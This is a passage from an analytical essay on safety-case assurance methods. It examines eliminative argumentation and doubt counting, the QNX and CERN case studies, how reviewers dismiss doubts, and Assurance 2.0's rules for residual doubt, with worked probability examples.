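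A system that has passed only the 4,100 tests and one that has passed only the 503 both have the grade 1|2 for this part of the argument, but the certainty is 1 − 0.999⁴¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98.3% for the first and about 40% for the second. A formula gives the difference here, but most doubts have no such formula, and a reader could not tell from the grade that the certainty differed.

Cohen had avoided the problem by ranking the variables and making each test include the earlier ones, so that a higher grade always meant better support. Graydon points out that the SEI method drops both conditions but keeps Cohen's notation. He recommends giving the count a different name from Cohen's "Baconian probability", and thinks that comparing grades requires some agreed order of importance. His criticism of the count is convincing, but he admits that safety engineers may have no evidence for deciding which of two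 doubts matters more, and his alternative depends on much the same judgement.

### Counts that change without any dishonesty

Two careful people can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts. The 2012 report illustrates this with its four-block program. If an analyst lists one doubt per block, a run through blocks 1, 2 and 4 leaves block 3 untested and the grade is 3|4. But the program has only two routes, one through block 2 and one through block 3. An analyst who listed one doubt per route would grade the same run 1|2. The authors conclude that nobody should use these grades to compare arguments with different structures.

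Other researchers have nevertheless put the counts into further calculations. Duan, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, turn them into a curve over the range from 0 to 1. As Graydon describes the method, the number of eliminated doubts becomes one parameter of the curve, α, and the number of remaining doubts becomes the other, β. The uncertainty is the distance between the curve's two inflection points, where it changes the direction in which it bends:

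uncertainty = 2 × √[(α − 1)(β − 1) ÷ (α + β − 3)] ÷ (α + β − 2).

For the keypad's grade of 4|6, α is 4 and β is 2, and the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.5. If an analyst splits every doubt in two, so that "the users were atypical" becomes "the nurses were atypical" and "the doctors were atypical", the grade becomes 8|12. The uncertainty then falls to about 0.31, even though the trial, the review and the logs are unchanged. Duan and colleagues intend a larger count to mean more confidence, because it suggests that the team found and dealt with more problems. That may often be true, but the formula gives the same result whether the team searched harder or only wrote a longer list.

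### The missing evidence about importance

Counting treats all doubts as equally important. Graydon says that defending this would need substantial evidence that the doubts in real safety cases are usually similar enough in importance for it to do little harm, and that nobody had published any. The lack of evidence also affects the rule for leaving doubts out, because a team that can't reliably tell important doubts from unimportant ones will omit the wrong ones.

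He says that the count might help, but that its supporters would have to identify a benefit, show that people get it in practice, and show that it outweighs the harm done when a better grade goes with a weaker argument. He knew of no published study of either of the last two points. The SEI authors had also acknowledged in 2012 that they still needed practical examples to find out how easy it is to identify and eliminate doubts and whether the method works for large systems.

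The lack of testing was common in the field. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. The twelve didn't include the SEI grade, but they did include a technique by Duan and colleagues based on the same kind of curve. Most of the proposals had a worked example that gave a plausible answer, but no experiment or historical study. Graydon and Holloway looked for cases in which each technique gave an implausible answer, usually by varying the proposal's own example, and found them for nine of the twelve.

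Graydon's bit-flip counterexample shows that the SEI count can mislead, but not how often it does. It would hold even if teams in practice nearly always listed sensible doubts of roughly equal weight, and in 2016 nobody could say whether they did.

### Reading the remaining doubts instead of the count

The SEI researchers have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that people should pay attention to the doubts that remain. In 2013 they called the second number in the grade "not so interesting", and in 2015 they advised readers to concentrate on uneliminated doubts because these represent the work still to do.

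The advice works well for the four-block program. Whether the grade is 3|4 or 1|2, the one remaining doubt concerns the untested block 3. The advice also helps with large safety cases. The authors suggest grading a main claim by pooling the doubts about its parts, counting any shared doubt once. If the keypad argument were part of a case in which the team had eliminated 94 other doubts, the combined grade would be 98|100. The same two doubts about users and conditions would remain, just as serious as they were at 4|6, even though the grade looks almost perfect.

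The *number* of remaining doubts can still mislead. Graydon's two teams each have one doubt left. An analyst who combined atypical users and atypical conditions into a single doubt about an "unrepresentative trial" would reduce the keypad's remaining doubts from two to one. The advice therefore works only if the reader reads the doubts themselves, and the grade then adds very little.

Even the wording of an open doubt may not show whether the doubt has been confirmed. According to Goodenough, if new unfavourable evidence agrees with an open doubt, the team may leave the argument unchanged. Suppose the manufacturer learns that every user in the keypad trial was a senior nurse. The doubt about atypical users was already on the list, so the entry and the grade of 4|6 can stay the same. The manufacturer now knows that the doubt is true, but a reader would still think that nobody had checked.

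Sometimes a team can calculate how much each remaining doubt matters. In *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, Goodenough and Weinstock (2015) consider a physical triangle whose short sides measure 3 and 4 and meet at a right angle. The claim is that the third side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. Pythagoras's theorem proves that the side is exactly 5 if the measurements are exact, but the measurements are known, with 99% confidence, only to within 0.02 for each short side and one degree for the angle. Allowing for these errors, they find 99% confidence that the third side is within 0.05 of 5 but only 66% confidence that it is within 0.02, so the claim fails even though the proof is perfect.

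The calculation also shows where to look for an improvement. An error of one degree in the angle changes the third side by about 0.042. Errors of 0.02 in the short sides change it by only 0.012 and 0.016. If the angle were exactly right and the other two errors were independent, their combined effect would be

√(0.012² + 0.016²) = 0.02,

which is just what the claim allows. The team should therefore measure the angle more carefully, and can leave the two sides alone. A count of three open doubts would not have told it that. Goodenough and Weinstock say that they were fortunate to have a way of making this calculation, and there is no comparable formula for the effect of atypical nurses on a keypad trial.

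The advice to look at the remaining doubts can't help with doubts that a team has omitted. At 4|4, the keypad's list of remaining doubts is empty, so a hospital that follows the advice will find nothing to ask about. Marking a doubt "assumed OK" is safer in this respect, because the hospital can still see the doubt about atypical users and ask why the manufacturer assumed it away. A team could get most of the same protection by keeping a separate list of the doubts it left out, with a one-line reason for each. Those doubts wouldn't count towards the grade, so nobody could use them to pad it. The list would take little time to write, and the engineer who distrusts the simulator could see that a colleague had decided that doubt didn't matter.

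## How well assessors judge which doubts matter, 2014 to 2026

When Graydon criticised the counting of doubts in 2016, nobody had published evidence on how people sort them in real projects. Engineers have since described several projects that used eliminative argumentation. Most of these accounts show how teams found doubts, and only one lets readers check doubts that a team had dismissed.

### The problems QNX had missed

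BlackBerry QNX prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and all six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, its engineers stopped asking programmers whether they followed a process and instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when the process was not followed. Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that the new approach uncovered more than twenty problems that the earlier safety cases had missed.

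One of them involved static analysis, in which a tool checks code for likely faults without running it. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they put a change out for review. They said that they did, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. When asked about exceptions, some said that code corrected after a review didn't always come with new results. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report. The programmers had applied their own consequence test, and the people who wrote the safety case never saw the doubts that failed it.

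Hobbs says that the engineers eliminated most of the doubts they raised, but gives no total and no rule for deciding when a doubt was eliminated. For problems it couldn't fix at once, QNX sent thirteen "concession requests" to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each one, QNX admitted a departure from the car industry's safety standard, set out a plan to correct it and promised regular progress reports. Someone outside QNX therefore knew about these problems and could object to the plans.

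This is a company's account of its own work. No second team examined the 2018 system by the old method, so some of the problems may have been found only because people looked again. Six earlier examinations hadn't found them, which makes that less likely. Hobbs also concedes that ordinary audits could have found every problem the paper describes.

### How many doubts stay open, and who accepts them

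Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy, reported in 2020 on seven safety cases that used eliminative argumentation. Four were for cars, two for railways and one for an industrial control system. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) gives their sizes as 14 to 513 nodes, the boxes in a diagram of the argument. Diemert's doctoral thesis, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), gives figures for three large arguments from the 2020 work and for two others. Those two cover a ventilator and a system that protects equipment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

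| Safety case | Doubts recorded | Residual | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Joyce, argument 1 | 153 | 19 | 12% |
| Diemert and Joyce, argument 2 | 130 | 28 | 22% |
| Diemert and Joyce, argument 3 | 79 | 7 | 9% |
| CERN | 105 | 9 | 9% |
| Ventilator | 81 | 37 | 46% |

Together, the five teams left 100 of 548 doubts (18%) residual. The ventilator's share could be high because it was less safe than the other systems, because its designers had less evidence when they wrote the argument, or because they were more open about their doubts. The figures exclude any doubt that a team considered but chose not to write down.

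Diemert says engineers should carefully consider residual doubts and judge whether they are acceptable. Diemert recalls that doubts that came up while a team was preparing a safety case delayed the deployment of at least one high-risk piece of infrastructure.

For the thesis, Diemert also interviewed 19 people who work on safety cases, with an average of 16 years' experience in the field. Twelve had used defeaters and generally found them valuable, but they had no clear rule for when to stop looking for more. One said the method had revealed about 25 problems nobody in the organisation had seen before. The interviews were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether this success had already been published. Diemert recruited the participants through professional contacts, so they may be keener on such methods than most engineers.

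*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit rule in an example about air traffic control. Controllers assign each aircraft a code. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, a controller's screen could show one of them at the other's altitude. The safety argument relies partly on simulations, and one doubt is that they didn't cover enough situations. Diemert and colleagues decide in advance that confidence on this point is high if an analysis of what the simulations covered is available, and low otherwise. The analysis isn't available, so confidence is low, which weakens every claim that depends on the simulations.

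A reader can see exactly what is missing and what difference it would make. The authors still rely on judgement to set the levels and to decide how much residual doubt to tolerate, because they think it impractical to demand none. The example includes only four doubts and omits others for brevity, so it can't be used as a project record. It also shows how easily labels can be applied inconsistently. The authors describe a doubt about whether the simulation models match the real world as "undeveloped" (not fully dealt with) in one place and "residual" (accepted) in another.

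Diemert's thesis goes further and builds a credibility test into a calculation. In its method, Certus, an assessor rates each doubt on a nine-step scale from rejection to certainty. Under one of the built-in rules, a doubt lowers belief in a claim only if its rating is above "uncertain", the middle step. This prevents far-fetched doubts from weakening a claim. But an assessor with no evidence either way would presumably also choose "uncertain", so a doubt that nobody had investigated would have no effect. Users who notice this problem can write stricter rules.

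### Three dismissed doubts at CERN

The most informative record concerns CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which sends beams of particles around a 27-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light. One beam carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. If a beam becomes unstable, the machine protection system has 400 microseconds to divert it into a block of graphite before it damages the collider.

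Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student wrote a safety case for this system using public documents. They recorded 105 doubts and sorted them by how well the documents dealt with each one. Three senior CERN experts then checked all of them, including those the team had dismissed. Viger and colleagues report the labels before and after the experts' check.

| Label | Team's count | After CERN's review |
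|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | 9 | 7 |
| Not explored in the documents | 6 | 3 |
| Some understanding | 24 | 14 |
| Understood | 50 | 57 |
| Well understood | 13 | 23 |
| Not relevant | 3 | 1 |

CERN's review changed the labels of 27 doubts. The team had underestimated how well 25 of them were answered, usually because it hadn't seen or fully understood CERN's precautions. It had dismissed the other two as "not relevant". The experts pointed to further documents describing CERN's precautions against both, so CERN's engineers had evidently thought these dangers worth guarding against.

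The team was therefore wrong about two of its three dismissals. Three cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. No harm followed, because CERN had already dealt with both dangers. If a team dismissed the same doubts about a new design, the dangers might not have been dealt with yet.

The label also combined two tests. The team defined "not relevant" as "does not represent a significant risk for the system", which concerns a doubt's consequence and perhaps its credibility, but not its relevance.

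Viger and colleagues summarise the result more favourably. All 102 doubts that the team had marked as relevant were relevant, a precision of 1. The experts counted 108 relevant doubts: these 102, two that the team had wrongly dismissed, one that the experts added, and three that they converted from claims. The team's recall was therefore 0.94 (102 of 108).

These scores mostly reflect the team's ability to think of doubts, with very little bearing on its ability to sort them. Of the 105 doubts on the list, 104 were relevant, so a team that called them all relevant would have scored a precision of 104 ÷ 105 ≈ 0.99 and a recall of 104 ÷ 108 ≈ 0.96. The sorting correctly removed one doubt and wrongly removed two.

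Dismissing the three doubts also saved little work. The protection system cost roughly $200 million, and its whole safety case took 91.9 working days, including the time spent learning how the system worked. That is about 0.9 days per doubt. At that rate, dealing with the three dismissed doubts would have taken less than three days.

The review left seven residual risks and three doubts that the documents didn't explore. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier account by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, describes ten doubts as exposing unmitigated risks that CERN's experts confirmed. Viger and colleagues claim only that the ten doubts are relevant and that the public documents don't describe them in detail. CERN may have dealt with some of them in ways it hasn't published.

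"Residual" is also ambiguous here. Millet and colleagues use the word only for accepted doubts, but the team used it when they couldn't find evidence in the public documents. As outsiders, they had no authority to accept a risk on CERN's behalf.

The experts who did the checking also co-wrote the paper, and they were judging their own organisation's system. They were well placed to know the right answers, but they also had some reason to think the system well protected. Viger and colleagues expect lower scores for systems that are less mature and less well documented.

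### Experts' estimates of risk

When a team can't look up how likely a danger is, it has to rely on somebody's opinion. Safety analysts usually give more weight to experts than to other people, and more to several experts than to one. They may also use a formal technique to elicit and combine the experts' estimates. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, conclude that experts' estimates of risk are not more accurate than other people's, and that methods of combining estimates don't make them more valid.

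This is a problem for the credibility test, which often relies on an expert calling a doubt improbable. Expertise is still useful, though. The CERN reviewers corrected the team by describing precautions and pointing to documents, which anyone could then check. An expert's explanation of why a seal will hold is evidence, but an estimate that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing is mostly a guess unless there is a record of such failures.

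Whether experts agree is a separate question from whether they are right. Nine of Diemert's 19 interviewees worried that assessments of confidence were too subjective, and one asked whom to trust when two people put in "totally different numbers". Neither QNX nor the CERN team published separate ratings of the same doubts by different people, so readers can't tell from their records how far assessors would agree about likelihood or severity. The closest evidence is the 27 changed labels at CERN, but they reflect a difference in knowledge more than in judgement.

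Most experiments on safety cases have not tested how well assessors judge which doubts matter. Of the twelve methods for calculating confidence that Graydon and Holloway surveyed, only two had an empirical assessment, and Viger and colleagues describe both. In one, 31 master's students judged arguments, and the mismatch between the method's formulas and their answers was about as large as the inconsistency in the students' own answers. This suggests that the formulas imitate human judgement fairly well, but not that the judgement is correct. In the other, 21 practitioners gave their views of a method in a survey, and nobody tried it on a real case.

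A direct test would plant known flaws in a safety argument, give reviewers a mixture of sound and unsound doubts about it, and count how many of the sound ones they dismissed. None of the studies that Viger and colleagues review does this, but their review covers only work on safety cases, and researchers in other fields may have run a similar test.

Organisations could also learn how often they wrongly dismiss doubts by picking dismissed ones at random and investigating them properly. CERN's experts checked three dismissals, but an organisation would have to check 59 and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 20 is wrong, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

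### Reviews that can't change anyone's mind

Good judgement does not help if a review would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts. In 2014 Andrew Rae and colleagues coined the term *probative blindness* for safety work that makes people more confident without providing any information about whether the system is safe. Reviewers may look so briefly that they would approve almost anything, or they may find a problem and explain it away, as Columbia's engineers did when the model predicted damage to the shuttle's tiles.

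Suppose a doubt has a 20% chance of being true. A careful reviewer dismisses 90% of false doubts but only 30% of true ones. If this reviewer dismisses the doubt, the chance that it is true falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

A hurried reviewer dismisses 95% of doubts, whether true or false. If this reviewer dismisses the doubt, the chance that it is true is still 20%. Both reviewers sign the same form, and a manager will probably find their dismissals equally reassuring.

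Managers can guard against this by deciding before a review what finding would make them delay or change the system. If they can't think of one, the review won't inform the decision. The delayed deployment that Diemert describes is useful evidence because it shows that a list of doubts changed what somebody did.

### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe, as hazard analysis has traditionally done.

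Supporters of defeaters largely accept the criticism and propose defeaters as the remedy. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that assessors of safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, and consider sceptical debate the best defence. Hobbs suggests asking engineers to argue that the system is *unsafe*, so that the same bias leads them to look for evidence of danger as eagerly as they would otherwise look for evidence of safety. Diemert and colleagues make a similar case but warn that a list of doubts doesn't by itself remove the bias, because somebody still has to judge whether the list is complete.

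QNX's experience supports the reply as far as finding doubts goes. A proper test would compare teams looking for defeaters with teams writing an ordinary safety case for the same system. Viger and colleagues review no study that makes this comparison, and neither Hobbs nor Diemert and colleagues report one.

The reply is weaker for sorting doubts than for finding them. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is unsafe has good reason to think of doubts. But somebody then has to decide whether the answers to those doubts are good enough, and at QNX the company that wanted the certificate judged that most of them were. The bias could return at that stage, and a long list of eliminated doubts would make it harder to see. Outsiders could check for it by sampling the eliminated doubts and asking whether the answers would have convinced them.

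### Safeguards against a wrong dismissal

Writers on safety cases recommend precautions such as a written reason for each dismissal, a second reviewer, independence from the developer and a condition that reopens the doubt. The evidence for all of them comes from project experience, and no experiment in these sources compares teams that used a precaution with teams that didn't. Much of that experience comes from one company, Critical Systems Labs, which took part in the CERN work, the air traffic control example and Diemert and Joyce's seven projects. The company also developed the software that the CERN team used to write its safety case.

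The CERN review gives some support to writing dismissals down. The experts could overturn two of the three dismissals only because the team had kept the dismissed doubts on its list. But some of Diemert's interviewees said that leaving doubts in an argument, even resolved ones, invites unfair criticism from readers who don't know the method, which gives teams a reason to leave them out. So a regulator who wants an honest list can't treat a long one as a sign of a bad system.

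The reason for dismissing a doubt has to include something a reader can check. The CERN experts would have known which fact to look up if they had read "We found no way for this fault to reach the beam," whereas "Not a significant risk" would have left them only the conclusion to dispute.

A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly dismisses 20% of valid doubts, and a dismissal stands only if both agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will wrongly dismiss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If half of each reviewer's mistakes come from the same source, such as an error in a manual they both trust, the figure is about 11%. If the second reviewer always follows the first, it stays at 20%.

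The reviewers should therefore record their opinions before they talk. In Diemert's thesis, for example, two analysts separately labelled the interview transcripts and agreed on 58% of the detailed labels. After discussion they agreed on 97%. They were labelling remarks, not judging hazards, and Diemert found that the discussions often led to real insights. But someone who saw only the 97% figure would think the labels had been obvious from the start.

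Talking also brings in knowledge that one person lacks. In the CERN project, each engineer wrote the argument for one part of the protection system, and often left a doubt open because they couldn't resolve it within that part. One doubt was that a beam with an abnormal density of particles might overwhelm the equipment meant to absorb it. The engineer responsible for the absorbers couldn't resolve this, but another part of the system monitors the beam's density. The team found six such links between its arguments, and all six helped to resolve doubts. Dismissing the density doubt as someone else's responsibility would have hidden the absorbers' dependence on the monitors.

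**Independence** protects against wishful thinking, and the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires more of it for more critical systems. Yet external auditors passed all six of QNX's earlier safety cases and missed the problems its own programmers later described. The CERN team was also independent, and it wrongly dismissed two doubts because it hadn't seen the right documents. Outside reviewers have less to lose by speaking up but know less than insiders, so they need access to internal records and the chance to question staff in private.

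**A condition for reopening a doubt** limits the damage if everyone has misjudged it. QNX couldn't immediately rule out the doubt that it was late in telling customers about safety-related bugs, and when it investigated, it found that it sometimes was. It added a measure of punctuality to its quarterly management review, so managers will find out if the problem returns. The missing analysis in the air traffic control example works similarly, because everyone knows in advance which document would change the rating.

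*A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation* (Rees, Casey and colleagues, 2023) also discusses how to draw performance indicators from CERN's safety case. The team focused on unresolved doubts, where monitoring might reduce the remaining risk. According to Viger and colleagues, CERN replied that it already tracked the corresponding figures. The exercise linked these existing measurements to the doubts they bear on without adding new ones, so an engineer who sees a figure drift can tell which part of the argument is weakened.

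For a rare disaster, the condition has to be an earlier event, such as a near miss, a change of supplier or a new use for the system. Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on it. The Nimrod's fire hazard kept its "Tolerable" rating even after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

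## Assurance 2.0 and the rule that every raised doubt counts, 2020 to 2025

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method under which a safety case can't reach its conclusion while any doubt remains open. The Nimrod safety case, by contrast, went ahead even though 40% of the hazards were still "Open" when BAE Systems handed over its work. Robin Bloomfield works at the safety consultancy Adelard and at City, University of London, and John Rushby works at the research institute SRI International.

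Assurance 2.0's standard is *indefeasibility*, which a conclusion meets if people have attended to every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts may stay, provided the team has examined them and made a deliberate decision about each. Eliminative argumentation lets a team leave a low-impact doubt off the list. In Assurance 2.0 the team can still decide that a doubt doesn't matter, but it has to record that decision in the case.

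### How a doubt spreads through an argument

Each reasoning step in Assurance 2.0 leads from one or more subclaims to a parent claim. A step can also have a *side-claim*, stating a condition that must hold for the step to work. For example, a team that argues a system is safe by addressing its hazards one at a time needs the side-claim that its list of hazards is complete. Steps should be *deductive*, meaning that if the subclaims and the side-claim are true, the parent claim must be true.

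A developer or assessor who distrusts part of the argument attaches a doubt to it. The doubt can point to a claim, a reasoning step, a piece of evidence or another doubt, and it can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Under rules that Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2024, every claim and every doubt has one of three values. A claim is *true* if the argument establishes it, *false* if the argument refutes it, and *unsupported* if it does neither.

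If an ordinary doubt is false, the argument stands as if nobody had raised it. If the doubt is true or unsupported, the claim it affects becomes unsupported, however much other evidence that claim has. A doubt that nobody has investigated is unsupported, so raising it is enough to make the claim unsupported. A parent claim is true only if its side-claim and all its subclaims are true. One unsupported claim therefore makes the claim above it unsupported, and so on up to the top claim that the system is safe.

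The rule that every raised doubt counts resembles Lewis's rule of attention, except that a safety team can't restore its claim by ignoring the doubt. The team has to refute the doubt, repair the system or the argument, or formally accept the doubt.

A doubt that proves true makes the affected claim unsupported but not false, because it usually shows only that the argument is inadequate. The exception is called an *exact* defeater, which precisely denies the claim it points to. If the claim is "the light works" and the exact defeater is "the light is faulty", refuting one establishes the other. A false subclaim doesn't make its parent claim false either. For example, if a light will work when its bulb is new, it may still work when the bulb is old.

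Doubts spread only upwards through the argument, though Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some should arguably spread downwards too. If a step near the top misstates what "safe" means, all the work below it may address the wrong question, but the claims there keep the value "true". Bloomfield and colleagues think that choosing which parts to fix cannot be reduced to a calculation.

The rule also has no effect until somebody raises a doubt. Clarissa/ASCE, the software that implements Assurance 2.0, treats every reasoning step and item of evidence as good unless a doubt is attached to it. Its designers preferred doubts to having assessors tick each step they accept, because a doubt records what is wrong. As a result, a step that three assessors have examined without raising a doubt looks the same on the diagram as one that nobody has read.

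### The electric light

In Bloomfield and colleagues' main example, an electrician has installed a light and somebody wants assurance that it is OK. The argument has three subclaims (that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK) and a side-claim that these are the only things to check. Evidence supports all four, so the top claim is true.

Someone then objects that the three checks aren't enough, because a part that works now might soon fail. The objection is correct if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is about to fail. The team finds that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, so they can refute the suggestion that it will soon wear out. They haven't yet looked into the switch or the wiring.

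| Claim | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb, switch and wiring are OK now | True | Evidence supports each |
| The bulb works now but will soon wear out | False | It is an LED |
| The switch works now but will soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated |
| The wiring works now but will soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated |
| The three checks aren't enough (the doubt) | Unsupported | None of the three possible failures is established |
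| The three checks are enough (the side-claim) | Unsupported | The doubt is unresolved |
| The light is OK | Unsupported | The side-claim is unsupported |

All the original evidence is still good, but one unanswered question about the future has removed support from the conclusion. The paper improves the argument by defining "OK" to mean that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use, and by adding a branch about the future. It acknowledges that it develops the doubt in such detail only to illustrate the rules. In practice, a team would agree at once that lights can fail and revise the case.

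Suppose the team also shows that the switch and the wiring will last. Under the published rule for an either/or step like this one, the doubt is true if any of its branches is true, and unsupported otherwise. Taken literally, the rule leaves the doubt unsupported rather than refuted even after the team has refuted all three branches, so the light still doesn't count as OK.

The reason for this strictness is that showing that three parts won't fail doesn't show that nothing else will, and the software, which doesn't interpret the words, can't tell whether the list is complete. The authors advise writers to use an exact defeater when they want a refutation to carry upwards. A team that doesn't know this will probably find it easier to answer a doubt by extending the main argument than by refuting the doubt directly.

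### What people still have to judge

The software leaves people to decide whether a doubt is relevant. If somebody attached "the lampshade is ugly" to the claim about the wiring, the whole case would become unsupported until a person removed the doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues expect a team to look into each doubt and then either develop it or "dismiss it as unwarranted", but they don't give a rule for telling which doubts are unwarranted. A team could therefore dismiss an inconvenient doubt before developing it enough for anyone else to assess.

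For doubts about evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby had suggested a more systematic approach in 2020. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] ÷ [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)],

where *e* is the evidence and *c* is the claim. The result is positive for strong evidence, about zero for evidence that makes no difference, and negative for evidence against the claim.

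In their example, a team relies on a checking procedure to decide whether each test result is correct, and trusts the procedure because it performed well on the previous version of the system. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound procedure would have had a 90% chance of performing so well and an unsound one 10%. The measure is then (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. But if the requirements have since changed, a procedure that is wrong about the new requirements could have done just as well on the old ones. Both figures are then 90% and the measure falls to zero, so the doubt about using evidence from the previous version matters. A doubt that left the measure at 0.8 could be set aside. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers, and the same comparison can be made with those.

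Judging what counts as *credible* is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, require that "no credible new information would change the assessment". A team has to apply this test to information it doesn't yet have. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this difficulty for hazards, since nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. They suggest that a team could support a claim of completeness by showing that it diligently followed a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This is practical, but such a team can still miss something. The test also wouldn't have settled the argument over the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate at Fukushima, where the experts disagreed about whether the new information was credible.

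The remaining judgement is whether a doubt that the team can't remove is small enough to accept.

### Classes of residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give their fullest account of these residual doubts in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. Some doubts come from uncertainty about the world. For example, engineers may design a spacecraft to survive two faults because no earlier mission has had more, but a third fault is always possible. Other doubts come from the limits of checking. Static analysis tools produce warnings that they can't resolve, and the people who review those warnings make mistakes.

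In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby defined residual doubts as those that a team is *unable* to eliminate or mitigate. Their 2024 paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, also includes doubts that a team has *chosen* not to eliminate. The wider definition is more realistic, since a team with enough money could resolve almost any doubt. But an assessor can ask a team to prove that it was unable to resolve a doubt, whereas a choice to leave one depends on what the team thinks is worthwhile.

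Under Assurance 2.0, if someone suspects that a reasoning step is wrong, so that its subclaims may not establish the parent claim, the team has to investigate and eliminate the doubt rather than accept it. If the step merely has an unconvincing explanation, the team should write a better one, though in some circumstances it may accept the doubt.

The team sorts the rest by risk, meaning likelihood multiplied by consequences.

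| Class | Definition | May it remain at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt is above the threshold for concern | No |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity are below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together are below the threshold | Yes |

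The authors give human review of unresolved static analysis warnings as an example of a minor doubt, and say that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100". Warnings about programming style could be negligible. The software reports the number of doubts in each class so that someone can monitor the totals.

The class can depend heavily on the consequences. One example in the paper is self-driving cars whose vision systems misread some scenes. If a car misreads a single video frame and gets the next one right, the error is harmless. But many separate causes may make a car misread a scene for longer. Each may be rare, but together they can still make the system fail quite often.

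The threshold has no numerical value. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts set it and judge the risks as best they can until someone develops better methods based on past experience. This is a weak point in an otherwise demanding method, given Rae and Alexander's conclusion that experts estimate risk no more accurately than other people. Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the problem slightly by asking only that each risk be well below the threshold, so experts don't have to estimate it exactly.

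The Assurance 2.0 documents also differ on which doubts may remain. The two-page summary *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls for eliminating all but negligible risks. A team with ten manageable doubts would fail under the summary but pass under the longer papers.

### How small doubts add up

Bloomfield and Rushby use probability to show why a team should look at its residual doubts together. Let C be the claim and let "deductive" mean that the reasoning has no gaps. The claim can be false in two ways, with or without a gap in the reasoning:

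P(not C) = P(not C | deductive) × P(deductive) + P(not C | not deductive) × P(not deductive).

No probability is greater than 1. Replacing P(deductive) and P(not C | not deductive) with 1 can therefore only make the right-hand side larger, which gives

P(not C) ≤ P(not C | deductive) + P(not deductive).

The chance that the claim is false is at most the chance that it is false when the reasoning has no gaps, plus the chance that the reasoning has a gap. If these are 1% and 4%, the bound is 5%. If the claim would be false in only half the cases where there is a gap, the true figure is 0.01 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.04 ≈ 3%, so the bound is conservative.

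The authors then divide the first term in the same way. If the reasoning has no gaps, the claim can be false only if some evidence or reasoning step is unsound. The probability that the claim is false is therefore at most the sum of three probabilities, one each for doubts about gaps, evidence and individual steps. Within each group, the probabilities of the separate doubts also add up.

The table shows what this means for a team that accepts doubts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each. The figures are invented.

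| Residual doubts accepted | Probability that each is true | Highest probability that at least one is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 40 × 0.1% = 4% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |

A manager who looked at the 40 doubts one at a time would see a 1 in 1,000 chance that each is true and might accept them all. Together they could leave up to a 4% chance (40 × 0.1%) that the claim is false. That limit holds however the doubts are related, so the team doesn't need to work out the relationship first. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9% if the doubts are unrelated, and only 0.1% if they all have the same cause and are true or false together.

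The classes don't fully protect a team from this kind of accumulation, because the authors apply the "manageable" test to one category of doubts at a time. Suppose the threshold is 2% and the team sorts its 40 doubts into four categories of ten, such as sensors, code review, testing and staff training. If each category adds up to at most 1%, all four pass, although the total could be 4%. A team that relied only on the labels might not notice this. Working out the bound would reveal it, because the bound adds up all the doubts in the case.

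The result also depends heavily on the estimates. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby added that a team must consider the likelihood of having wrongly classed a doubt as residual. Suppose that a team thinks a doubt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, but that there is a 5% chance that it has misjudged the matter badly and the real figure is 1 in 10. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006,

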